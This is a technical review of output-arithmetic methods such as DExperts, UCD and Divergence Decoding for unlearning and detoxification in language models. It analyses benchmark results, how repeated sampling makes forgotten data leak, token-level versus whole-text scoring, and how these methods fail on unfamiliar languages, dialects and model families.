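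The toxicity and arithmetic results differ because of what the small tuned model could already do. It gave no toxic answers, so the large model only had to adopt that behavior. But the small model solved just 23% of the arithmetic problems, and the difference between two small models can't supply a skill that both mostly lack.

### News articles

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested UCD on the MUSE news articles with a 13-billion-parameter base model and two 7-billion-parameter auxiliaries, averaging the results over three runs. The table also includes negative preference optimization (NPO) combined with further training on the retain set. NPO is a common training method that lowers the probability of the forget set while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

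| System | Verbatim memory | Knowledge of forgotten articles | Knowledge of retained articles | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCD, α = 0.01 | 57.0 | 44.3 | 42.6 | −100.0 |
| UCD, α = 0.5 | 26.9 | 41.0 | 45.7 | −99.9 |
| UCD, α = 1.0 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 | 9.6 |
| NPO with retain set | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 64.6 |
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 0 |

At α = 1.0, UCD comes within half a point of the retrained model on verbatim memory and within about two points on both sets of questions. The verbatim result is the most informative because that score had to drop a long way, from 57 at α = 0.01, where the auxiliaries have almost no effect. At that same setting, the system scores only six points higher than the retrained model on questions about the forgotten articles, so those questions hardly distinguish successful unlearning from failure.

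The privacy result is less certain. The mean score of 9.6 is outside the range that Lee and colleagues accept, and the reported spread is ±6.7. The score also jumps from −99.9 at α = 0.5 to 9.6 at α = 1.0, with no α tested in between. The one-sided form, UCS, kept slightly more knowledge of the retained articles (46.7) but suppressed too little, scoring 27.1 on verbatim memory and −80.4 on privacy leakage.

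On TOFU, Suriyakumar and colleagues report that UCD on a 70-billion-parameter base model reached a utility of about 62%, compared with 45% for the retrained model. They consider this an improvement and attribute it to the known effect of contrastive decoding on text quality. The higher utility may well be useful to a customer, but if the goal is to match the retrained model, it is a discrepancy of about 17 points.

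### Invented authors

Merchant and Levy made an 8-billion-parameter model forget 10% of the TOFU authors, which means 400 questions. With two 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries and the linear rule, Divergence Decoding gave these scores:

| System | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
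| α = 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| α = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| α = 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| α = 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| α = 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

At α = 1.5, the aggregate score equals the retrained model's, and each of the three component scores is within 0.03 of the retrained model's. The best methods that change the base model's weights directly reached 0.67 in the same comparison. This is strong evidence that the combined system behaves much like a model never trained on these authors, on the questions it was prepared for.

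A higher aggregate score doesn't always mean a closer match to the retrained model. The rank rule with k = 20 had an aggregate score of 0.85, higher than the retrained model's. Its memorization score was 0.80, well above the retrained model's 0.53, and its privacy score was lower, at 0.81.

Divergence Decoding did less well on verbatim text. On questions about the MUSE news articles, it only slightly outperformed the strongest earlier methods, and it was worse than some of them at preventing word-for-word reproduction. Merchant and Levy suggest that simple filters work well for blocking known strings, and that auxiliary language models are more useful when answering a question takes some understanding. Their experiment with trigram models, which predict each token from the two before it, supports this, since the models worked surprisingly well on some of the news tests but failed almost completely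 on TOFU.

UCD's close match on verbatim text from the same news benchmark may differ from this result because its auxiliaries were larger. They had 7 billion parameters each, while Merchant and Levy's main ones had 1.3 billion. Larger models tend to memorize more text word for word, so UCD's auxiliaries could probably identify more of the tokens to suppress. Merchant and Levy's scores on the news articles also improved noticeably when they used auxiliaries with 2.7 billion parameters.

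### Images of dogs

The same arithmetic works on any model that draws from a probability distribution one step at a time. Merchant and Levy applied it to an image generator that builds a picture from a sequence of discrete codes. They randomly split ImageNet's dog classes evenly between the forget and retain sets and trained one auxiliary on each. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each generated image showed the requested class.

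By this measure, the forgotten classes appeared in 97% of the images without the auxiliaries, in 20% at α = 1 and in 1% at α = 5. The retained classes stayed at about 96%. These percentages are averages of the judge's probability of answering "yes". Since nobody trained an image generator without the forgotten classes, it is unclear whether 20% or 1% is closer to what retraining would give.

The images of forgotten classes also got worse. In pairwise comparisons, where equal quality would give 50%, a second AI judge preferred them to the untreated images 38% of the time at α = 1 and 31% at α = 5. For retained classes, it preferred the treated images 52% of the time at both strengths. Merchant and Levy estimate that a user would need two attempts on average to get an image that avoids the forgotten class and is at least as good as an untreated one. At 31%, about three attempts would be a better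 estimate.

### Two methods whose results conflict

The papers that introduced offset unlearning and ULD reported good results on TOFU. In Merchant and Levy's comparison, however, offset unlearning has an aggregate score of 0.28 and ULD 0.40, both below simple gradient ascent at 0.63.

For offset unlearning, the conflict is smaller than it looks. Its low aggregate score comes almost entirely from a utility of 0.13. It scored 0.78 on memorization and 0.69 on privacy, so with a utility of 0.9 its aggregate, a harmonic mean, would have been about 0.78. Huang and colleagues had also already measured serious damage. They adjusted the learning rate until each method's answers about forgotten authors overlapped with the correct ones about as much as the retrained model's did. At that setting, offset unlearning with gradient ascent scored 41.0 on the retained authors, compared with 95.8 for the retrained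 model and 51.2 for the same training applied directly to the large model. On real authors, though, it scored 75.0, compared with 52.3 for direct training. The paper judges offset unlearning favorably because it compares it with direct training, which also did a lot of damage.

A system can also match the retrained model on one measure while failing on others. When Huang and colleagues used offset unlearning to train a system to answer that it didn't have the information, overlap with the correct answers fell to 36.3, slightly below the retrained model's score. But the system still gave the correct answers an average probability of 91.5%, compared with 98.3% before treatment. Ji and colleagues also got poor results with offset unlearning. Utility on the 10% task was between 0.02 and 0.48, compared with 0.62 for the untreated model. The low score in 2026 is credible because three groups found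 heavy losses.

ULD's results are harder to explain. On the same 10% task, Ji and colleagues reported a forget quality of 0.48, far above the threshold of 0.05, and no loss of utility. They used the epoch with the best forget quality, which can't be identified without a retrained model. Merchant and Levy gave ULD 0.40 for memorization, 0.39 for privacy and 0.42 for utility. Because all three scores are low, a change of metrics is less likely to explain the difference. ULD suppressed less than it needed to match the retrained model, and its privacy score was almost the same as the untreated model's 0.38. It also lost more than half of its utility.

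An assistant that has learned its task badly would produce this pattern, and one possible cause is missing training data. When Ji and colleagues trained the assistant without paraphrases of the forget set and without wrong answers, forget quality fell from 0.52 to 10⁻⁷ and utility from 0.62 to 0.53. Merchant and Levy describe no such data for ULD, and their learning rate was twice as high. They also used a newer base model, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2, so the original choices of layers and subtraction weight may no longer have been suitable.

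Other rows in the comparison also raise doubts about the tuning. A method called LUNAR has exactly the same four scores as the untreated model, which suggests that it had no effect at the chosen setting. Even standard methods can score very differently from one comparison to another. Dorna and colleagues gave NPO an aggregate of 0.15, while Merchant and Levy gave it 0.67. The retrained models scored 0.58 and 0.78, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, but that difference is much too small to explain the gap for NPO. Dorna and colleagues selected settings without looking at the privacy score, and they warn that the ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. The 0.40 is therefore weak evidence against ULD. A new run with the paraphrases and wrong answers, on the newer base model, would be a fairer test.

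### Suppressing too much

Suppose the woman in the home address example lives on a street with ten houses. A model that was never trained on her address might give each house number a probability of about 10%. If the combined system gives her number almost no probability and the other nine about 11% each, anyone who can see or estimate the probabilities can work out where she lives, because her number is much less likely than it would be in a model that never learned it.

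The TOFU scores show this happening as α grows. Between α = 1.5 and α = 3.0, the memorization score rises from 0.56 to 0.76 while privacy drops from 0.95 to 0.64. The aggregate barely changes because one score offsets the other. Without privacy in the aggregate, the best strength is about 3.3, with a score of 0.85, whereas the retrained model would get only about 0.70. A developer who tunes α this way will therefore suppress too much. Dorna and colleagues point out that the privacy scores need a retrained model for comparison, so a company without one has little choice but to tune this way.

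The most extreme example among output combinations is Who's Harry Potter, a 2023 method that Lee and colleagues included in their tests. It trains a copy of the base model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in probabilities, rather than in logits. On the news articles its verbatim score was 19.7, very close to the retrained model's 20.8, so a tester who checked only for word-for-word reproduction would have found an excellent match. But its privacy leakage was 109.6, which means the attack could separate forgotten articles from unseen ones almost perfectly. (The published table calls this under-unlearning, but by the benchmark's own definition a large positive score means the opposite.) The method also did much worse on questions about the retained articles, scoring 28.3 compared with 55.0 for the retrained model.

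The rank rule would have the same problem more severely if it set logits to minus infinity, because a forgotten text could then have a probability of exactly zero. To measure privacy, Merchant and Levy used a milder version that lowers the selected logits to the kth-largest value in the original distribution, and the privacy score of 0.81 is for this version.

How much it matters if a method suppresses something too strongly depends on the purpose. Nobody is harmed if a chatbot is less abusive than a model that never read abuse, but Merchant and Levy give a financial example where it matters. An analyst who wants to know how a model would have judged the economy before 2008 needs it to forget the crisis. If observers at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, a system that suppresses the crisis too strongly would give a lower figure, and the analyst's test would be misleading.

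### What it costs to run

The extra computation, about 2n/N, is 25% for an 8-billion-parameter model with two 1-billion-parameter auxiliaries, but about 108% for UCD's 13-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter auxiliaries. Merchant and Levy timed more than 1,200 combinations of models, and the results closely matched the formula. Response time grew by less than 0.1% in most configurations because the auxiliaries can run on separate processors at the same time as the base model, though the operator still has to pay for those processors.

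Suriyakumar and colleagues report the minimum hardware needed for a 70-billion-parameter base model. Preparing UCD took two 48-gigabyte GPUs, while gradient ascent on the base model took eight 141-gigabyte H200 GPUs. Running the model afterward takes four H200s with UCD and one with gradient ascent.

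## Repeated sampling and long outputs

Most of the results so far come from one answer per question, but a user who doesn't get the secret address at first can ask again. At any finite steering strength, the combined system still gives the address some probability, so each new answer is another chance for it to appear.

### Many small chances

In the three-token example, the secret has a probability of 16.6% at α = 1. The chance that it appears at least once in ten draws is 1 − 0.834^10, or about 84%. At α = 2, the chance is 9% in ten draws and 61% in a hundred.

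| Steering strength α | One draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.93% | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% | 34% |

It takes about 4 draws to have an even chance of seeing the secret at α = 1, 74 at α = 2 and 1,650 at α = 3. Each additional unit of α multiplies the number of draws by about 20, which matters to someone typing requests by hand but very little to someone using a script. One long answer can have the same effect as many short ones. If an unwanted word has a 0.04% chance of appearing at every step, a 1,000-token answer has about a one in three chance of containing it.

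In the toxicity test by Liu and colleagues, 12.8% of the harmless openings led DExperts to produce something toxic at least once in 25 continuations. If every opening carried the same risk, about 0.5% per continuation, nearly all of them would produce something toxic within 1,000 continuations. But if only that 12.8% of openings carried any risk, further sampling would not raise the percentage. The actual distribution of risk is probably between these extremes, but the result for 25 continuations alone is not enough to determine where.

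Sampling settings also affect what a tester sees. The temperature, T, divides all logits before softmax, so a low temperature favors the most probable token more strongly. At T = 0, called greedy decoding, the program always picks that token. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p, and sets the rest to zero. In the three-token example at α = 1, greedy decoding always produces the wrong alternative. At T = 0.2 the secret's probability is 0.25%, and at a top-p of 0.8 it is zero, because the other two tokens together have 83%. A tester who uses any of these settings could approve a system that gives the secret in one draw out of six under plain sampling.

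Truncation blocks some tokens entirely, but DExperts applies it to the base model's predictions, so it blocks only tokens that the base model was already unlikely to generate. A memorized secret can therefore still be generated.

### Measuring leakage over many answers

Scholten and colleagues had already found that plain sampling recovers much of the knowledge that treated models no longer show under greedy decoding, as *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) recounts. They averaged the leakage over answers, however, and an average doesn't show what a persistent user can get. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore score the worst of k answers to the same question:

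leak@k = E[ max(S_1, …, S_k) ]

Each S is a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer one response reveals, and E is the expected value. If the score can only be 0 or 1 and each response leaks with probability p, leak@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as in the table above. The benchmark result is the average leak@k over all questions.

To estimate it, they generate 200 responses to each question. If c of them leak, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain at least one leak:

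1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A single leak among 200 responses gives an estimate of 64% at k = 128. The estimate is right on average, but for one question it can depend heavily on one response.

The study tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 400 TOFU questions, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 100 questions about the MUSE news articles, and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on questions about hazardous biology. On TOFU, a separate language model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. All the unlearning methods tested change the model's weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about output arithmetic.

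The next table gives leak@k for TOFU at T = 1 with no truncation. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are more recent training methods. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples the treated model, adds leaking responses to the forget set and trains again.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
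| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Leakage grows with k for every model, but more slowly than it would if all questions were equally likely to leak. If they were, the retrained model, which leaks in 16.9% of individual responses, would give the correct answer at least once in 16 responses about 95% of the time. The measured figure is 44.7%, so some questions must leak often and others hardly at all.

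Reisizadeh and colleagues report that methods almost always keep their ranking as k, the number of sampled responses, grows. LoUK is an exception in their table. It leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO when each is sampled once, but more often when each is sampled 128 times, so a company that compared the two on single responses could choose the wrong one.

Averages can hide changes too. The model treated with NPO answered 19% of the forgotten questions correctly under greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its responses were correct under plain sampling. The average changed little because sampling raised the rate of correct answers from 0% to 10.7% on questions the model had missed under greedy decoding, but lowered it from 100% to 62.4% on those it had answered correctly.

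Top-p had more influence than temperature. On TOFU, leakage stayed almost flat at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.2, but it rose clearly at T = 0.2 without truncation. With a top-p of 0.2, the most likely token becomes the only candidate whenever its probability is at least 20%, so repeated answers are nearly identical. A low temperature makes rare tokens rarer without excluding them. A company could reduce leaks by fixing a low top-p, as long as users can't change the setting, but the text would be less varied.

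### The retrained model also guesses

The retrained model never saw the forgotten TOFU authors, yet for 62% of the questions about them, at least one of its 128 responses was correct. Many of these questions can be answered by guessing. For example, 128 attempts to name the genre of an invented author called Carmen Montenegro may well include the correct answer, historical fiction.

The same thing happened with the news articles. One question was about the new number of bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Under greedy decoding, the retrained model produced a string of meaningless codes, but the worst of its 64 sampled responses contained the correct number, 669. This could be a guess, since 669 is close to 666. The retrained model also produced the correct number of job cuts at Vodafone, 11,000, in the worst of 128 responses.

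The right target for leak@k is therefore the retrained model's curve. NPO's 74.5% at k = 128 is about 12 points above that target, a much smaller failure than 74.5% alone would suggest. RULE's 4.1% is far too low if the aim is to imitate retraining, although Reisizadeh and colleagues present near-zero leakage as success.

Repeated sampling also makes excessive suppression easier to exploit. An uninformed model that names each of the ten house numbers on the woman's street 10% of the time has about a one in 38,000 chance of never naming hers in 100 answers. An outsider who asks 100 times and sees every number except hers can work out which one the company suppressed, without access to any probabilities.

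### After the first token

The first token of a long secret may be the hardest to extract. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that once sampling produces one sensitive token, the model assigns much higher probability to the rest. Their example is a question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" an average probability of 0.18. After "£4", it gave "5" a probability of 0.64, and the probability reached 0.86 by the last digits.

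These probabilities are high but well short of certainty, and they are averages over only two leaking responses out of 500 samples. Choosing responses because they leaked also favors cases in which the model was already confident. The general mechanism is still plausible because a language model's earlier output becomes part of its input. If the price appeared in only those two of the 500 responses, there would be about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once in 128 responses.

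Output arithmetic may have an advantage here because the program applies the correction at every token. If a secret has three tokens and the correction holds each one to a probability of 16.6%, the whole secret appears in about 0.5% of answers. If the correction works only on the first token and the other two always follow it, the secret appears in 16.6% of answers.

The auxiliaries determine which case is closer to the truth. Given the first half of a common street name, even an expert that was never trained on the address may predict the second half. The difference between the two auxiliaries is then close to zero, so the base model completes the name as before. The protection is strongest on tokens that only the forget set makes predictable, such as the house number.

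### Divergence Decoding and outright bans

Merchant and Levy ran leak@k on TOFU with three versions of Divergence Decoding: the linear rule, the rank rule and a model distilled from the linear system. They report that the distilled model matches the retrained model, while the linear and rank versions "remain competitive". They plot these results but don't give the values. "Competitive" is a weaker claim than a match and doesn't specify the size or direction of the gap, so it doesn't establish that either rule reproduces the retrained model's curve.

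Oddly, the distilled model comes closer to the retrained model than the linear system it learned from does, and Merchant and Levy do not explain why. The distilled model may be an imperfect copy whose errors happened to bring it closer to the retrained model. The auxiliaries had also trained on the TOFU authors, so the result is evidence about repeated attempts on familiar material, not about unfamiliar kinds of input.

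The rank rule bans tokens outright, so it can keep a secret from appearing even in a million draws. This works only if the secret is among the k tokens on which the small models diverge most, where k is the number of banned tokens, not the number of samples. If the secret ranks just outside that group, the ban leaves its logit unchanged. The milder version used for Merchant and Levy's privacy scores offers no guarantee under repeated sampling.

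The ban also applies to tokens, not facts. A model can write 669 as one token, as "66" followed by "9", or in words. The ban would have to include a necessary token from each of these forms, and a model sampled repeatedly will eventually try many of them.

### Scoring tokens and scoring whole texts

Output arithmetic has another limitation, but only when an answer has more than one token. Dekoninck and colleagues proved that the sum of logits is, by their criterion, the best compromise between the models at the next token, but making the best compromise at each token doesn't necessarily give the best distribution over complete texts.

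Suppose the base model first writes "a" or "b", each with probability 0.5. It then writes either an unwanted word or a wanted one. The probability of the unwanted word is 0.9 after "a" and 0.1 after "b", so half of the model's texts end in it. After either letter, the anti-expert gives the unwanted word a probability of 0.5 and the expert gives it 0.1. At α = 1, the ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities multiplies the unwanted word's weight by 0.2 and the wanted word's by 1.8.

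Applying the rule token by token leaves the first choice at 50:50. After "a", the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the unwanted word and 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 for the wanted one, so each gets 50%. After "b", the products are 0.02 and 1.62, so the unwanted word gets 1.2%. The unwanted word therefore appears in 25.6% of all texts, the average of 50% and 1.2%.

Now apply the same ratios to complete texts and rescale only once, at the end:

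| Text | Base model | Ratio | Whole-text result | Token-by-token result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, unwanted | 45% | 0.2 | 9% | 25% |
| a, wanted | 5% | 1.8 | 9% | 25% |
| b, unwanted | 5% | 0.2 | 1% | 0.6% |
| b, wanted | 45% | 1.8 | 81% | 49.4% |

The unwanted word's share is 10%, so it would appear at least once in ten answers 65% of the time, compared with 95% under the token-by-token rule.

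The difference comes from softmax. The two products add up to 0.36 after "a" and 1.64 after "b". Softmax rescales both sums to 1, which discards the information that "a" usually leads to trouble. Scoring whole texts keeps that information and lowers the probability of "a" from 50% to 18%. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) derives the missing factor, called the future correction, for a rule of the same form, which contrasts one model's outputs under two different prompts. It shows that leaving this factor out gives the exact result only at the last token.

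Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found a similar mismatch in GPT-2. They multiplied its probabilities under the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to get people who were both. Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", because "a" is a plausible next word under either prompt. They also scored 200 completions under a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author. The scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-text product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product. This is one example with an old model, and it multiplies two distributions without dividing by an anti-expert's.

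Whole-text scoring is better for a developer who only wants less abuse, but it may be worse for imitating retraining. If the forget set affected only the second word in the example, a retrained model would still begin with "a" half the time. The token-by-token rule preserves this rate, but whole-text scoring wrongly cuts it to 18%. When the auxiliaries reproduce the difference between the base and retrained models exactly, the products at each step already add up to 1, so the two approaches agree. When the log-difference is off by the same amount for every token at a given step, softmax removes the error, but whole-text scoring keeps it.

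### Correcting the samples and what it costs

A program can't list every possible text to rescale them together. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the result by generating many texts, called particles, at once. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses it to make a single model's output satisfy outside constraints, and Chan and colleagues use it to combine models.

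The program picks each particle's next token with the token-by-token rule, then multiplies the particle's weight by the sum that softmax would have discarded. When the weights become too unequal, the program draws a new set of particles from the old set in proportion to their weights, so texts with high weights get copied and those with low weights get dropped.

With 100 particles in the two-step example, about 50 begin with "a" and 50 with "b". At the second step, their weights are 0.36 and 1.64 respectively, so resampling leaves about 18 with "a" and 82 with "b". About 9 of the 18 and 1 of the 82 have the unwanted word, which gives the correct 10%.

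Sequential Monte Carlo reaches the exact whole-text distribution only as the number of particles goes to infinity, but in Chan and colleagues' experiments the approximation improved little beyond 10 to 25 particles. On a task that required structured data files, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 0.33 seconds per answer by itself and 1.93 seconds when they combined two prompts token by token. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with 10 particles, about 2.4 times as long as token-by-token combination, and 19.54 seconds with 75. When the models had different vocabularies and the program had to work byte by byte, each answer took 76 to 155 seconds.

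Subtraction may need more particles than these tests suggest. When a program multiplies the probabilities of several models, the sum at each step can't exceed 1, but dividing by an anti-expert's probabilities can make it much larger. A few particles can then dominate the rest. Chan and colleagues did not test such ratios.

The same problem arises when researchers try to make a single model's answers more reliable. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du raise the probability of each whole text to a power. They prove that lowering the temperature at each token gives a different distribution. *Power-SMC* (2026) traces the difference to rescaling the probabilities at every token instead of once for the whole text, and corrects it with sequential Monte Carlo. Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes changes to a text and accepts or rejects them. On a set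 of math problems, their method took about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, according to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026). *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that samplers for this purpose still miss their target distribution under realistic limits on computation.

It is also unclear how much the correction improves answers. When Chan and colleagues combined two prompts for the Phi-4 model on a word-sorting task, accuracy rose from 26.2% with token-by-token sampling to 28.5% with 10 particles. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), a similar correction mostly changed the wording of answers and not how well the model did the task, so the researchers kept the token-by-token method, which takes less compute. Neither experiment involved a secret or an anti-expert. The two-step example suggests the correction matters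 most when an early, harmless-looking choice makes an unwanted ending likely and the auxiliaries can't predict that ending.

Developers can also do the extra computation once, during training. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains a model on weighted complete answers so that ordinary sampling approximates the whole-text distribution. The paper also shows that a weighted loss on next-token distributions cannot reach this target. Distilling a combined system by copying its next-token probabilities therefore does not fix the problem. In the two-step example, a perfect student would produce the unwanted word 25.6% of the time, just like its teacher.

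## Inputs the auxiliary models were not trained for

In most of the tests so far, the auxiliary models had trained on the same authors, articles or kind of abuse that the testers asked about. On less familiar inputs, output arithmetic can fail in two ways. The rule multiplies each base probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α, and both failures come from this factor.

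Suppose someone asks in Finnish for the woman's home address, which the anti-expert has learned only from English pages. Both auxiliary models give the street name a probability of 0.001. The ratio of their probabilities is 1, so the street name keeps roughly its base-model probability of 0.80. Raising α doesn't help, because 1 to any power is 1.

The other failure occurs when the auxiliaries differ for a reason unrelated to the unwanted behavior. If the anti-expert's training comments contained more slang than the expert's, the anti-expert might give a harmless slang word a probability of 0.04 where the expert gives 0.02. At α = 2 the rule divides that word's weight by 4, and at α = 4 by 16. A developer who raises α because something unwanted got through may therefore only damage harmless text.

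Training can limit this damage on text like the training data. ULD, for example, trains its assistant model to keep its output flat on the retain set. But that training does not determine how the assistant model responds to text unlike the forget and retain sets.

### Implicit hate

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested DExperts on a kind of abuse that its anti-expert had little training on. They used the original expert and anti-expert, with GPT-2 Small as the base model and α = 1.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts raised the share of continuations scoring below 0.5 for toxicity from 95.8% to 100%. The share with DExperts was 98.5% on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice against minority groups without slurs or swearing.

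The paper attributes the 1.5-point gap to the anti-expert's training on openly abusive comments, which taught it little about coded language or stereotypes presented as fact. This explanation fits how DExperts works, but the experiment doesn't establish it because it didn't test uncorrected GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts. DExperts prevented most of the toxic text if GPT-2 alone would have produced it 10% of the time, but made no difference if that rate would have been 1.5%. The ToxiGen outputs were also 30 tokens long instead of 20, which gave toxic text more chance to appear.

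The scorer is a bigger problem. Surana and colleagues used Perspective API, which they acknowledge may not reliably detect implicit hate. A polite sentence that stereotypes a group can score below 0.5 and count as safe, so the real failure rate could be much higher than 1.5%. The perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they generated only one continuation per prompt. If 0.5% of continuations were toxic, there would be more than a one-in-three chance of finding none in a sample of 200.

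The small gap is therefore very weak evidence either way. A better test would be to run GPT-2 with and without the auxiliary models on the same ToxiGen prompts and have people rate the outputs.

Surana and colleagues also found that ToxiGen prompts took 3.2 seconds each instead of 2.0, and they suggest that the system does more computation on difficult prompts. But the arithmetic takes the same amount of computation for every token, and longer outputs could explain most of the difference. Generating 30 tokens instead of 20 would by itself raise the time to about 3.0 seconds.

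### Other languages

In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) tested DExperts in nine languages, with the multilingual model mGPT as the base. They compared it with Goodtriever, which replaces the two auxiliary models with two searchable collections of text, one toxic and one not. At each step, Goodtriever looks up the 1,024 stored contexts most similar to the current text and uses the tokens that followed them to calculate two sets of scores. It then combines these scores with the base model's logits by the same rule as DExperts.

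The measure was again the toxicity score of the worst of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. In six languages with plenty of available text, including English and Russian, DExperts reduced this score by 28% and Goodtriever by 38%. In a later experiment that included Arabic, Hindi and Korean, DExperts reduced it by only 13% and Goodtriever by only 31% for those three languages.

The auxiliaries' training data explains much of DExperts' weak result there. Pozzobon and colleagues had translated the same 3,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic English comments into every language. When they translated different comments for each language instead, the reduction in the three languages rose to 43%. The original training comments apparently had too little variety, which a developer can fix.

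In all these comparisons, the auxiliaries had trained on every language tested. Pozzobon and colleagues also added languages one at a time, so some of their results cover languages the auxiliaries had no comments in. With English comments alone, DExperts lowered the toxicity measure in the five other languages by an average of about 0.06, from a base model average of 0.37. This is about half the effect of training on all six languages. Goodtriever lowered it by only about 0.02 per language. When they started with French instead, the gap between the methods was smaller, with reductions of about 0.05 for DExperts and 0.04 for Goodtriever.

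DExperts probably carries over better because a multilingual model represents different languages in partly the same way, so training it on English also changes how it handles Spanish. By the same reasoning, an anti-expert built from a multilingual model might give the woman some protection in Finnish, but one built from an English-only model would not.

These figures depend on Perspective API too. When Pozzobon and colleagues translated 50 toxic English sentences into Portuguese, 34 of them scored higher in Portuguese. The score for "I say I like women, but I don't" rose from 0.31 to 0.67. They therefore compare each language only with its own uncorrected result. This comparison helps if the scorer is harsher in one language than in another, but not if it fails to recognize some kinds of Korean abuse.

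### Trigram models and other model families

An auxiliary model can also fail when a familiar fact appears in unfamiliar words. Merchant and Levy's trigram auxiliaries are an extreme case because they respond only to very short sequences of tokens. These models worked on some news questions, most of which Merchant and Levy found were worded much like the training articles. They did not work on TOFU, which asks for longer answers to more complex questions.

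A trigram anti-expert might therefore block the woman's address after the exact words of the original web page, but not after "Which street is her house on?" Increasing the strength, α, does not make up for this. The best α for the news questions was 10 with trigram models, compared with 0.8 for the 1.3-billion-parameter auxiliaries. Merchant and Levy recommend trigram models for blocking verbatim copying because these models add almost no computation.

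They also tested auxiliaries from families other than the base model's, which was Llama. These are the aggregate scores on TOFU:

| Auxiliary family | Linear rule | Rank rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| OLMo | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Gemma | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.56 | 0.50 |

All six scores for the auxiliaries from other families are below the 0.63 that simple gradient ascent reached in the same comparison, so they don't support Merchant and Levy's description of these auxiliaries as close to the same-family baseline. Utility was 0.41 to 0.79, compared with 1.00 and 0.95 for the Llama auxiliaries, so the corrections damaged harmless answers as well as missing material that was meant to be forgotten.

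The two auxiliaries in each pair still came from the same family, so their shared behaviors should have canceled. One possible cause is the program that matches vocabularies, which can apply one auxiliary token's correction to several base tokens that begin with the same letters. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this matching by converting every model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the small unit computers use to store text. They then used proxy-tuning to transfer instruction training from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

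Accuracy on grade-school math problems rose from 55.3% to 76.6%, although the small tuned model alone reached only 51.9%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test rose from 27.8% to 59.5%, compared with 35.2% for the small model. Auxiliaries from another family can therefore work well, so the vocabulary matching is a plausible cause of the poor TOFU scores. However, instruction training is a broad change that different models may learn in similar ways, while facts about an invented author are much more specific. Running TOFU with byte-level combination would help separate the two explanations.

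### Dialects and minority topics

The clearest evidence of damage to harmless text comes from two papers on detoxification. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods on GPT-2 Medium. One of them, GeDi, is similar to DExperts, which was not tested. GeDi combines the base model's probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on comments that people had rated for toxicity.

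Xu and colleagues compared the models' perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African American English and on equivalents in what they call White-Aligned English. Uncorrected GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the African American English tweets. As they increased GeDi's strength, the ratio grew to almost 400. Perplexity also rose on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activity, it rose by a factor of 4.3 on these tweets and 2.1 on the White-Aligned ones.

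The generated text also got worse. Crowdworkers judged whether GeDi's or GPT-2's continuations stayed on topic better, and they chose GeDi's only half as often when the prompt was in African American English. GeDi continued one such tweet with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

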